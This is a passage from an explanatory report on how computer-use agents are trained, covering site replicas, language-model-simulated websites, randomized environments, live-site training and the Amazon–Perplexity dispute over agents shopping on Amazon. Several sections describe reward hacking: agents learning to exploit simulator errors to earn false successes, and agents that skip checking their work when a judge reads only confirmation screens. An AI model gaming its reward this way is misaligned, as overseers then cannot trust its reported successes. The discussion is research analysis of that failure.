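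Xie and colleagues describe the available evidence as a list of observations, each made up of a screen, an action and the next screen. Many different programs could produce the same list. Suppose a replica's builder cancels a hotel booking on the real site three days before arrival and pays no fee. The site may allow free cancellation until 48 hours before arrival, until six o'clock the previous evening, or only for members with a clean record. A replica with any of these rules would match what the builder saw, but an agent trained on the wrong one could cost a user the price of a room.

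Some of a site's rules can't be seen until someone triggers them, such as a fraud check that might lock an account after several cancellations in an hour. Rare errors are also easy to miss. If a form fails once in 1,000 submissions, a builder who watches 100 submissions has about a 90% chance of never seeing it fail. Wang and colleagues say their imitations leave out several features of real sites, including logins, connections to other companies' services, network delays, rate limits and rare server failures.

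Builders can open a menu on the real site as often as they like, but to see what follows "Confirm cancellation" they have to cancel something, and to see what follows a payment they have to make one. The replica is therefore most likely to rely on guesses where a mistake would be serious.

Small errors can also add up over an episode. If the replica shows a wrong screen at 1% of steps, an agent has a 17% chance of seeing at least one during a 19-step task like the Shopify example. A capable agent will recover from many of these errors, so fewer than 17% of tasks would fail because of them.

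Even if a replica's screens matched the real site's exactly, the replica would not reproduce the consequences for users. Both might display "Your refund is on its way", and the agent would behave the same way on each, but on the real site, a user would be worse off if the refund never arrived.

A replica's convincing appearance is weak evidence that it works like the real site. Xie and colleagues compared their replicas of five sites with those of *WebHarbor*. In a blind comparison of 14 pages, three people judged Xie and colleagues' versions closer to the original on 12 and called the other two ties. But *WebHarbor*'s versions passed 23 of 30 planned interactions, while Xie and colleagues' passed 19.

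Builders' own tests are not much of a safeguard either. Xie and colleagues looked at 219 cases in which a coding agent had approved its own replica. A separate model rejected 139 of them and documented a specific defect in 39. The two checks did not always cover the same version of a site, so the comparison is rough. In one case where the versions matched, the coding agent had reported no broken images, but the separate model found some on three pages.

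### Deeper replicas and help from the owner

Supporters of replicas can accept all of this and answer that builders should guess less. Several projects from 2026 try to do so, in different ways:

| Project | Websites | What the builder works from | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv, Chae and colleagues | 149 | Screenshots | The same coding agent |
| CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues | 94 | Web research and screenshots | Another agent, against a specification |
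| WebAnything, Xie and colleagues | 244 | Screens recorded before and after actions | A separate model, against the recordings |
| *WebHarbor* | 153 | The live site and a list of tasks | Human reviewers |

Xie and colleagues address the problem of missing evidence most directly. When their checking model finds a discrepancy, it determines whether the replica contradicts the recordings or the recordings are too thin to tell. The coding agent repairs the replica if there is a contradiction, and returns to the real site to record more if the evidence is too thin. The recorded cost averaged $2.63 per site, excluding some model use. The method still can't record actions that are unsafe to perform on the real site.

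*WebHarbor* uses human reviewers to check its sites. In a pilot with 26 automatically built sites, reviewers found broken or shallow interactions on 14, such as buttons that did nothing. Each site in the full collection therefore went through two or three rounds of review, at one to two hours a round. The builders also add plausible wrong choices, so that an agent can't succeed by clicking the only product on the page. The sites average 37 pages and about 1,300 images, compared with 14 pages and less than one image for the web applications in CUA-Gym.

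Better data helps too. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a Microsoft project that extends WebHarbor's replicas, fills its databases mainly from real sources such as ESPN, Stack Exchange and OpenStreetMap, which should prevent errors like the Korean crumb cake. *Fara-1.5* (2026), also from Microsoft, focuses on six applications, including email, a calendar and a marketplace, and has people work with a coding agent to give each application coherent data and realistic workflows. Pandya and colleagues likewise count depth of behaviour among the main things that make an environment useful.

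Proponents also reply that a replica has to match the original only where the agent will go. An agent can learn to return a parcel, for example, without a copy of Amazon's entire catalogue. *WebHarbor* follows this principle by building the pages and functions that a list of tasks requires. This approach works best for agents that stay on the expected path, but an agent in training often leaves it. *WebHarbor* describes its sites as imitations, with static substitutes for some interactive maps and live tickers, and warns that success on them does not guarantee equal performance or safety on live sites.

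Deeper replicas are also harder to maintain. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web design, used purpose-built sites instead of close clones, partly because extending a clone requires first working out the original's architecture and design decisions. Real sites keep changing, too. When the *WebHarbor* team ran an older set of tasks on live websites, 22% of the tasks were obsolete because the sites had changed. A replica of the earlier versions would still have rewarded agents for completing those tasks.

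The best way to reduce the guesswork is to involve the company that owns the product. Barber and Denain point out that a company like Salesforce or Slack knows its interface and unusual cases better than anyone. They list OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe, and Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. The details are mostly private, but Barber and Denain think the product owners probably often help create environments or tasks.

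An owner could go further and supply the real program in a container, with invented customers. Owners may want to withhold some parts, such as fraud checks, which are less useful once outsiders can practise against them. Even a booking company's complete code would not include the bank that processes the refund or the hotel's own software and staff.

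## Second view: an invented environment is enough to teach the skill

The builder of a hotel replica has to guess when cancellation stops being free, but on the second view a wrong guess does little harm. The agent needs to learn to read a screen, plan a few steps ahead and recover from errors, and it can practise all of this on an invented hotel site. A person who has cancelled bookings on several sites can usually manage on a new one, because they know to look for a deadline even if they don't know what it will be.

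Supporters add that variety teaches this better than accuracy. An agent trained on one perfect replica may learn that "Cancel" is the third button down. If it trains on hundreds of made-up sites with the button in different places, that rule stops working and the agent has to read the label. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training data should be diverse, informative and "causally grounded", meaning that each screen follows sensibly from the last action, but that the environment need not be perfectly realistic. The AI researcher Alexander Doria argued more moderately in posts from July 2026 that imperfect simulation is good enough early in training, and that developers should save costly real environments for later stages.

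The test of this claim is whether ψᵣ, the agent's score on real software, rises after training, and whether it rises as much as it would have with practice on real software. The gap G is of little use here because an invented site has no real counterpart whose score could be subtracted.

### A language model in place of the website

The most radical kind of invented environment has no website code at all. A language model writes each screen when the agent needs it. The hotel task would run like this:

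1. The developer gives the model a prompt that describes its role, the actions open to the agent and the starting state, including the three reservations.
2. The agent reads the first screen and chooses an action, such as clicking "Cancel" beside one of the Lisbon bookings.
3. The model receives that action, along with everything that has happened so far, and writes the next screen. This might be a page that states a fee and asks for confirmation.
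4. The agent responds to the new screen, and the exchange continues until the agent finishes or runs out of steps.
5. The same model, or a separate one acting as judge, decides whether the agent succeeded and so sets the reward.

The model therefore replaces the transition rule *T* and often the reward rule *R*. The developer resets the environment by starting again from the same prompt. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) found that a model could write realistic replies from descriptions of the tools and an example of their use, without access to the real system or its data.

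The screens are usually text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* represents a web page as an accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons, fields and labels that a browser gives screen readers. An agent that works from screenshots would have to learn to interpret images elsewhere.

### DreamGym

Chen and colleagues at Meta and several universities built a system of this kind, called DreamGym. Its simulator is a small language model trained on recorded interactions from public datasets. Another model first annotated every recorded step with an explanation of why the action led to the next screen, and the simulator learned to write similar reasoning before each prediction. It produces a clean list of the items on a page and leaves out most of the page's code.

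At each step, the simulator M predicts the next state s′ and the reward r:

(s′, r) = M(history, task, similar past steps)

The similar steps come from a store called a replay buffer, which starts with real recordings and grows as the agent practises. The reward is 1 if the agent has completed the task at the final step and 0 otherwise.

DreamGym also generates its own tasks by making harder versions of those on which the agent's rewards vary most. The variance, p(1 − p) for a success rate of p, is highest when half the attempts succeed. Without this task generator, agents improved at first but levelled off sooner.

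Chen and colleagues compared DreamGym with ordinary training on three benchmarks: WebShop, a text-based imitation of an online shop; ALFWorld, a text game about household chores; and a smaller version of WebArena. "Real" training in this comparison means practice in the benchmark's own program, not on a live site. These are the success rates for one of the three agents, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

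| Training method | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded examples | 20,000 | 35.1% | 68.0% | 5.5% |
| GRPO in the real program | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| GRPO in DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then the real program | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Chen and colleagues say that training in DreamGym alone matches real training on WebShop and ALFWorld, which slightly overstates their results. Across three agents and two training algorithms, DreamGym training scored 1 to 9 percentage points lower in 10 of 12 comparisons. That is still close for agents that had never used the programs they were tested on. Agents that also had a short stage of training in the real program outscored those trained entirely in it in 15 of 18 comparisons across all three benchmarks, with a sixteenth of the real steps.

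For WebArena, the paper's text gives success rates above 30%, but its results table shows 9.1–14.5% for agents trained only in DreamGym and 4.8–7.3% for those trained in WebArena itself. The DreamGym agents did much better in relative terms and needed only a third to a fifth of the training time, but they still failed at least 85% of the tasks.

The zero in the table also excludes the recordings of the real programs that the simulator learned from. A simulator trained on 10,000 recorded steps could train an agent to just over 50% on WebShop. DreamGym therefore avoids new interaction with the real programs, which is the dangerous part when actions are irreversible. A hotel company could record customers cancelling bookings they wanted to cancel anyway, and an agent could then practise in a simulation built from those recordings without cancelling any more real bookings.

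The agents seem to have learned a somewhat general skill, since those trained in a simulated WebShop did better on WebArena than models that had imitated examples from WebArena itself. The skill did not extend to household chores, where agents trained on web tasks did much worse.

### Fictional worlds

The strongest successor to DreamGym is *Qwen-AgentWorld*, in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained one model to simulate seven kinds of environment, including websites, Android phones and search engines. The team trained it on more than 10 million recorded interactions.

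For search, the team created 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. One contained a ranking of smartphones in 2029, with invented models from real brands. The agent couldn't answer from memory, so it had to search, and it was unlikely to mistake the results for facts about the real world.

The agents then took WideSearch, a test of gathering tables of information from the real web. The smaller agent's score, which combines accuracy and completeness, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The same model reached 45.6 when it trained with a live search engine. A larger agent's score rose from 70.1 to 74.0.

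The invented search engine probably worked better for training than a real one because it was harder to use. The team instructed it to keep full answers out of its search summaries, which a developer can't do with a live search engine. The agent therefore learned to open the pages, and did so about four times per task, up from 2.5. Live search summaries often contained enough information, and the agent trained on them cut its page visits to 1.5 per task.

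Search was also the environment that models simulated least faithfully. On the team's own fidelity test, the best score for search was 37.8 out of 100, compared with 70.1 for calls to software tools. The agent still improved at real search, which is good evidence for the second view.

The results for tool use are less favourable. On Tool Decathlon, a test covering 32 applications, training in the simulator lowered an agent's success rate from 32.4% to 31.5%. The rate rose to 36.1% only when the team gave the simulator a summary of the hidden state and instructions for each response, including planned errors. The team based these instructions on successful runs in real software, so the improved simulation was less invented than the first. Tools that edit files or records make changes that the simulator has to track, which a search does not. Cancelling a hotel booking also makes such a change,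 so it is much closer to tool use than to search.

In a separate experiment, the team generated 4,000 environments in the style of OpenClaw, a platform for personal agents that handle email, scheduling and files. Practice in them raised scores on two related tests from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general-purpose Qwen model simulated the environments instead, the first score rose by about a point and the second didn't improve, so the quality of the simulation matters. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) also found that practice in a simulated web raised an agent's success at filling in forms in a real browser from 25.6% to 44.4%.

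### Domain randomization

The argument for variety comes from robotics. A robot's trainers may not know the exact friction of a real floor, so they change the friction, weights, lighting and textures throughout training. This is called domain randomization. If the range is wide enough, the real world looks to the robot like one more variation. In the notation used earlier, training seeks the policy π with the highest average score over many settings ξ:

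maximize E[ψ(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn at random from a chosen range

No single setting has to match reality, but reality has to fall within the range or close to it. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) translates the method to software, with misspelled or noisy text in place of faulty sensors, and temporary errors in place of motors that don't respond as expected. It also adds distracting tools and misleading descriptions. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) compares training on fixed screenshots to training with "a single simulator skin", and alters saved web pages before displaying them again. For the hotel task, a developer might vary:

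- **Layout:** "Cancel" moves from a button to a menu, or appears beside "Change dates".
- **Wording:** the button reads "Release this room".
- **Delays:** the old list of bookings stays on the screen for several seconds after the cancellation.
- **Errors:** the site reports a timeout although the cancellation went through.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this on an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it in one environment, tested it in others, then repeated the training with irrelevant details added to the screens in about half the attempts. For agents trained in WebShop, the added details raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, on a laboratory game from 13.8% to 15.5%, and on a box-pushing puzzle from 9.0% to 11.8%.

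The same experiments show how limited the general skill can be. Before the WebShop training, the model scored 18.0% on the laboratory game and 14.1% on the puzzle, so the training left it worse at both, even with the added details. Realism didn't explain which environments harmed other skills least. Training on the abstract puzzle preserved them better than training on the more realistic household game, although four environments are too few to establish a rule.

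More environments seem to help. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, generated 1,000 invented applications, from shops to finance tools, for about $57 per hundred. Training on 10 of them made a small agent much worse, training on 100 made it substantially better, and training on 526 helped further. An AI reviewer found bugs in 83% of a sample of these applications, so the agents evidently didn't need perfect software. But the agents called tools directly and never saw a screen, so the study doesn't show whether variety also teaches an agent to navigate a page.

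Randomization covers only what the developer thinks to vary. If every invented hotel refunds the customer immediately, an agent can practise on a thousand of them without learning to check whether a refund arrived.

### The booking that comes back

The main objection to using a language model as the environment is that the model doesn't keep a consistent record of what has happened. For example, an agent might cancel a Lisbon booking and see a confirmation on the next screen, then find the booking back on the list two screens later. An agent that checks its work would then cancel the booking again or conclude that the first attempt had failed. If the judge looks only at the confirmation, an agent that never checks scores as well in fewer steps.

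*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such mistakes. It gave seven leading models the complete current state of an invented application, an action, and the code that carries it out. The models had to predict the application's reply and every resulting change to its data. They got the data right at least 99% of the time when nothing was supposed to change, but only 10–23% of the time when something was.

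The replies were much more accurate than the data. Five of the models produced the exact reply in 64–82% of the cases where the data changed, while the other two often formatted it wrongly. A simulated hotel system could therefore return a correct cancellation message while its records still held the booking, and the agent would have no way to tell.

The test was strict, since a single wrong field counted as a failure and some fields contained clock times that no model could have predicted. The models also answered without the extended reasoning that DreamGym and *Qwen-AgentWorld* use. But the test was easier than simulating a whole episode in one respect, because each model received a correct copy of the state at every step and did not have to build on its own earlier mistakes.

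Training can make these errors worse, because reinforcement learning favours whatever earns reward. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, trained an agent in a simulated WebShop and replayed its purchases in the real program. False successes, which the simulator accepted but the real program rejected, rose from 37 of 1,024 attempts after 30 rounds of training to 131 after 75 rounds. False failures stayed between 8 and 12. Part of the rise may reflect the agent completing more purchases, but a rise would also be expected if the agent were learning to exploit the simulator.

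One false success can distort a whole group of attempts. Suppose the simulator reports two successes in a group of eight, and one is false. Under the GRPO formula, the false success gets an advantage of about +1.7, so training reinforces it. With the correct reward, its advantage would have been about −0.4. A group of eight false successes gives no training signal, because the rewards are identical. Mao and colleagues found that 422 of 434 groups with an error had distorted advantages.

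*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem. It defines a simulator as exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the simulator but below it in the real environment, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The proof doesn't establish how much harm will follow, and a looser definition allows a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid exploitation.

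### Keeping the simulation honest

One reply is to store the state in a database and let ordinary code change it. The applications in *Agent World Model* work this way, so a cancelled booking stays cancelled even though the hotel is fictional. Wang and colleagues compared these applications with GPT-5 acting as the environment for the same tasks and tools. Agents trained with the databases had higher overall scores on all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, an 8-billion-parameter agent scored 53.8 before training, 52.5 after training with GPT-5, and 65.9 after training with the databases instead.

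It isn't clear that better memory caused the improvement. The score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where remembering earlier changes should matter most, rose only from 43.9 to 45.0, and most of the overall gain came from other parts of the test. Storing state in a database guarantees consistency, but the environment can still have unrealistic rules, such as an absurd cancellation policy.

Recorded interactions can make a simulated environment behave more realistically. When Chen and colleagues removed DreamGym's replay buffer, which stores past interactions, success fell from 63.9% to 59.2% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 9.7% on WebArena. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compiles old interactions into a guide to how the software behaves and keeps a separate record of the current episode. A model proposes each screen and any changes to that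 record, and a program checks the changes before saving them. Because the guide and the record are separate, the system can use a recording of someone else's cancellation to show what a confirmation looks like without adding that person's booking to the simulated account.

When Long and colleagues replayed agents' actions from this simulation in the real environment, which was two text games for that test, the actions remained valid more often. The experiments measured the simulation's accuracy and did not test whether agents learn more from it.

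The remaining reply is Doria's: finish on real software. Mao and colleagues tried several orders of training over 150 rounds, again with WebShop's own program as the real environment:

| Order of training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulator only | 56.5% |
| Real program, then simulator | 58.5% |
| Simulator, then real program | 62.5% |
| Real program only | 63.5% |
| Real program for 30 rounds, then a mixture | 64.5–68.5% |

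Agents that started in the simulator and finished in the real program scored within a point of agents trained only in the real program, with half the real practice. They also did better than agents trained in the reverse order, as expected if Doria is right. But the agents that did best started with the real program and returned to it throughout training. The test had 200 tasks, so differences of four or five points could be chance, and the ranking is tentative.

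Mao and colleagues also found a way to use the real program less. The agent practises in the simulator, and the developer replays only a quarter of the groups in the real program, choosing those where a corrected reward would probably change the advantages most. An agent that had previously trained only in the simulator reached 61.0% after further training with this method, compared with 53.5% when the developer chose the groups at random.

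Replaying a purchase is harmless in WebShop because nobody ships anything. But replaying a simulated cancellation on a live hotel site would cancel someone's booking, so an outside developer would have to run these checks on a replica or find tasks that are safe to practise on the live site.

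## Third view: training has to finish on live sites

Some sites are much easier to copy than others. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley argued in July 2026 that cloning works well for an interface like Slack's or Stripe's and less well for google.com. A likely reason is that Slack displays a company's own channels and messages, which a developer can invent for a replica. The look of Google's search page is easy to copy, but the results depend on an index of the web and on ranking methods that outsiders can't see.

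Supporters of the third view extend this point to most commercial sites. They accept that simulation can teach an agent most of the job, but hold that the last part of its competence comes only from the real system. For the hotel request, a live site might add:

- **Constant redesign.** The "Cancel" button moves next month, or disappears into a chat window.
- **Personalised results.** The site shows a frequent guest different offers and menus, so the same clicks can lead to different pages.
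- **Login redirects.** A click on "My trips" sends the agent to a login page at another address, then to a request for a security code, then back to the home page.
- **Bot detection.** The site asks the visitor to prove that they are human, or quietly stops responding.
- **Huge amounts of content.** The search box returns thousands of hotels, many with similar names. Size alone makes some sites awkward to copy: WebArena's version of Wikipedia takes up 89 GB.

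A developer who knows about any of these problems can add it to a replica. The case for live practice is that the real site also has problems nobody thought to add, and that each problem occurs there at its true rate. A developer might set a replica to require a security code at 5% of logins without knowing whether the real site does so at 1% or 50%.

### Practice on 127,645 websites

*WebGym*, a January 2026 project from Microsoft and two US universities, shows that training on live sites can work at scale. The researchers merged ten existing collections of web tasks and expanded them into 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. Twenty sites account for about half of the tasks, and the rest are spread across more than 127,000 others.

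For each task, GPT-4o wrote a checklist of facts that a correct attempt must establish. One task is to find out from a pet food maker's Polish site how much food a British Shorthair cat needs each day. Its checklist covers the cat's age, weight and activity level as well as the amount of food. The number of facts is the task's difficulty rating. GPT-4o also split hard tasks into easier ones. For example, a request to find a piano concert, with nine facts to check, became five tasks with three to seven facts each.

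GPT-4o then judged the attempts. It picked out the relevant screenshots, checked every fact against them and gave a reward of 1 only if they supported all the facts. The checklist changed the verdict on a task that asked which foods the Whole30 diet eliminates and why. The agent listed the foods but gave only general reasons. A judge with just the task description passed the attempt, while a judge with the checklist failed it, as a human rater did.

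The training method was a simple version of REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. It looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[R × (log π(a₁) + log π(a₂) + …)]

where R is the reward, either 1 or 0, and each π(a) is the probability that the agent gave to an action it took. Every action in a successful attempt becomes more likely, and failures have no effect. The researchers also discarded steps after which the screen hadn't changed, so that the agent wouldn't learn to click uselessly on its way to a success. They chose this method for speed and stability, but it has another advantage on live sites. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't compare attempts at the same task, so it can do without resets.

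The test consisted of 1,167 tasks, each on a different site that was not in the training set. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved from 26.2% to 42.9%. GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 of the tasks. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing half of the subject areas from the training set lowered the best score from 34.5% to 31.0%, so variety seems to help on live sites as it does on invented ones. Cutting the maximum number of steps per episode by a third raised the best score from 38.2% to 42.9%, perhaps because the agent learned less from attempts that had succeeded only after many aimless steps.

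These results don't show that live practice was necessary, because the researchers didn't train a second agent on simulated versions of the same tasks. Training on live sites also left out some of their difficulties. Sites blocked the agent more often as training went on, and the researchers kept a list of those sites so that later training could avoid them. The agent's instructions were to switch sites if it met a CAPTCHA, a test to block bots. As a result, it got the least practice on the sites with the strongest defenses against bots.

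### Recorded and invented pages

Such problems led Kar and colleagues to keep reinforcement learning off the live web altogether. In their view, timeouts and bot detection make live training unstable, and constant changes make experiments hard to repeat. Their project, Weblica, uses the recorded pages and invented sites described earlier. A local page responds to an action in 50 to 150 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds under the usual browser setup, which sped up training as a whole by 30–40%.

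The skills for the invented sites came from Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites. A model attempted the test's tasks, then GPT-5.2 extracted the skills involved and sorted them into 144 groups, such as choosing dates or using maps. A coding agent built each site around one skill, with a subject drawn at random from 1,160 and a visual style from 961. Without the random choices, the sites all looked much the same. The training set contained 2,560 of these sites.

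Kar and colleagues started from the same base model as WebGym and tested the trained agent on three sets of live tasks:

| Live test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| DeepShop (shopping) | 24.1% | 34.2% |
| WebTailBench (less common tasks) | 21.8% | 33.5% |

The skills came from one of the three tests, which could have given the agent an unfair advantage there, but it improved about as much on the other two. But the training wasn't completely offline, because before reinforcement learning the agent learned to imitate 51,700 successful attempts that a larger model had apparently made on live sites.

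WebGym's agent gained about 17 percentage points and Weblica's about 11, but the tests and judges were different, so we can't tell from these gains which method is better. Weblica includes a more informative comparison, in which agents trained only on invented sites beat agents trained only on recordings of real pages by 3.9 points on Online-Mind2Web and 3.3 points on WebTailBench, but lost by 1.6 points on DeepShop. If agents lacked the look and content of real pages, the recordings should have done better. But recordings respond only to actions that someone has already taken, which limits what agents can learn from them despite their realism.

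Kar and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between their simulations and real websites. The recordings are snapshots that miss later updates and much of the behaviour of complex applications, and the invented sites "do not yet model all aspects of real websites". The researchers expect better generative models to narrow the gap, so they are more optimistic than supporters of the third view. Their tests also give the agent one fixed goal, whereas a real user might change their mind halfway through.

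### When the site changes

A website redesign can undo an agent's training. *TimeWarp*, published in March 2026, measures how large this effect is, using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different eras. Search boxes move between versions, tables of contents appear and disappear, and the fifth version of the shop has pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and 231 goals stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the version.

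The researchers trained small models to imitate successful attempts by a stronger agent. These are the success rates for one of them, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that read the pages as text:

| Training | Version 1 (oldest) | Version 5 (today's style) | Version 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 only | 13.6% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
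| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest version raised the agent's score on that version by one point but cut its success rate on the modern version by about half. Training on five versions improved its performance even on the sixth, which it had never seen. Some of that improvement may come from having more examples, since five versions supply roughly five times as many as one.

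Agents that work from screenshots may be more fragile. An untrained Qwen model's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across the versions when it saw screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons, and from 19.4% to 27.5% when it read the pages as text.

This evidence only partly supports the third view. It confirms that redesigns are a serious problem, but the remedy that worked was training on a set of simulated versions. A live site offers only its current version, so an agent that finishes its training there may need to train again after every redesign. Retraining can also make an agent worse on versions it has already learned. When agents trained on version 6 were then trained on version 1, their scores on version 6 fell.

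Collecting new examples after a redesign may take little human work. In *TimeWarp*, people corrected a written plan for each task on one version of a site, and a stronger agent then followed the plan on all six. It succeeded in 757 of 768 cases. A plan such as "find the product, compare the sizes, place the order" still works after a redesign that would make recorded clicks useless.

### Training in the program where the agent will work

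The third view also predicts that an agent will gain something from practice in the particular software it will use. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning of Computer-Use Agents for Environment Adaptation*, tested this with a method called ACuRL, which needs no human examples:

1. The agent explores a program freely and looks through documents, slides or emails gathered from the web.
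2. GPT-5 studies recordings of this exploration and writes 256 tasks for the program.
3. The agent practises the tasks with a form of GRPO, and a separate model judges the attempts.
4. GPT-5 writes harder versions of the tasks that the agent has mastered and breaks up those that it can't do.
5. The agent trains on the new tasks, for three rounds in all.

Xue and colleagues trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter agent for three rounds in each of six desktop programs, then tested every copy in all six. The last column below gives the best score in each program by a copy trained in a different one.

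| Program | Before training | Trained in this program | Best agent trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (slides) | 31.1% | 40.7% | 35.1% |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 6.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| Writer (documents) | 10.8% | 15.6% | 15.3% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 35.5% | 57.8% | 48.9% |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 10.8% | 28.0% | 17.2% |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 17.2% | 24.2% | 23.2% |

The paper's summary gives the gains as 4–22%, although the gain in Calc was only 2.5 percentage points. Practice in the target program mattered most in KAlgebra and Thunderbird, where it beat practice elsewhere by about 11 and 9 points. It made almost no difference in Writer and Celestia. So an agent can sometimes learn the last part of a skill only from the software itself, but much of the improvement is general skill it could have learned in another program.

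An agent can also learn new software and keep most of its earlier skill. One that learned Impress and then KAlgebra scored 36.7% on Impress, compared with 40.7% before it learned KAlgebra. Xue and colleagues suggest that it kept this skill because training left about 80% of the model's parameters nearly unchanged.

None of this training used a live account. Each attempt ran on its own isolated machine with the original program installed, so the experiment supports training in the real program, but not necessarily on a live site.

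### When users supply the reward

A company with a popular product can skip the practice environment and train its model on its customers' real tasks. It releases the model, records how people respond to the model's work and uses those responses as the reward.

The code editor Cursor described such a system in September 2025, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore. Cursor illustrated the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

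0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that programmers accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

Code edits suit this method because a mistake does little harm. The programmer sees the whole edit before it takes effect, judges it within seconds and can reverse it later. The model also makes suggestions so often that the company can gather a large amount of new data within hours of releasing it.

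A bank transfer has none of these advantages. Under Cursor's rewards, the model should make a suggestion even if it has a 70% chance of being unwelcome, and nobody wants an agent to send money at those odds. A customer may make only a few transfers a month, may not discover a wrong one for days, and may never get the money back. Learning by trial and error also requires the agent to try things that might be wrong, with the customer's money.

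An agent could propose an action and learn from whether the user approves it. For the hotel request, it might ask whether to cancel the first Lisbon booking, and a rejected proposal would be as harmless as a rejected code edit. But the reward would measure approval instead of the outcome. A user who didn't notice that the first booking was non-refundable might say yes, and training would reinforce an expensive mistake. Programmers can also accept code with a hidden bug, but they usually have tests and colleagues to catch it.

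### Judging attempts from the outside

If users don't supply the reward on a live site, a language model usually has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and its mistakes matter most when success is rare. Kar and colleagues' judge agreed with people 88% of the time. Suppose a judge is wrong about 12% of successes and 12% of failures, and an agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts. The judge would approve about 9 of the successes and about 11 of the 90 failures, so more than half of the attempts that training reinforced would be failures.

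WebGym's checklists made GPT-4o a stricter judge, so it approved fewer failures but also rejected more successes. This is a sensible tradeoff when the agent learns only from approved attempts. Xue and colleagues' judge did better still, with 94.5% of its approvals correct in a human check, but it could compare the state of the program before and after each attempt. An outsider judging attempts on a live site sees only the pages. These may be enough to check the answer to a factual question, but for a cancellation they show only the site's confirmation, not whether the cancellation took effect.

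### Amazon and Perplexity

Even a perfect judge would not give a developer the right to practise on someone else's site. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has become the main test of whether an agent may use a site against its owner's wishes. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop covertly sending the agents in its Comet browser into Amazon's store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued four days later, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

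In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon and barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order also barred Perplexity from creating Amazon accounts for that purpose, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order during the appeal.

The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on August 4. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Comet runs on the shopper's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions back. The court concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or California hacking law. On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid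 To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case then returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and now relies on contract law, meaning the conditions customers accept when they use the store. No court had issued a final judgment by then.

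The August ruling probably gives little protection to a developer that trains agents on live sites. It concerns an agent acting for a shopper, and a training run has no shopper. By the court's reasoning, the developer itself would be accessing the site, and it would also have accepted the site's conditions if it had opened an account.

The ruling also doesn't require a site to let agents in. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the day before it filed the new complaint. Constantin reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the service, and that Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon's spokesperson said that such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

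### Live practice without the damage

Even with the owner's consent, live practice could still harm other people, such as hotel staff and guests. The simplest safeguard is to restrict live practice to read-only tasks. Most of the examples in *WebGym* are read-only, such as finding the date of a marathon or the best-rated mover in Honolulu. The agent adds some traffic to the site but doesn't change anyone's booking.

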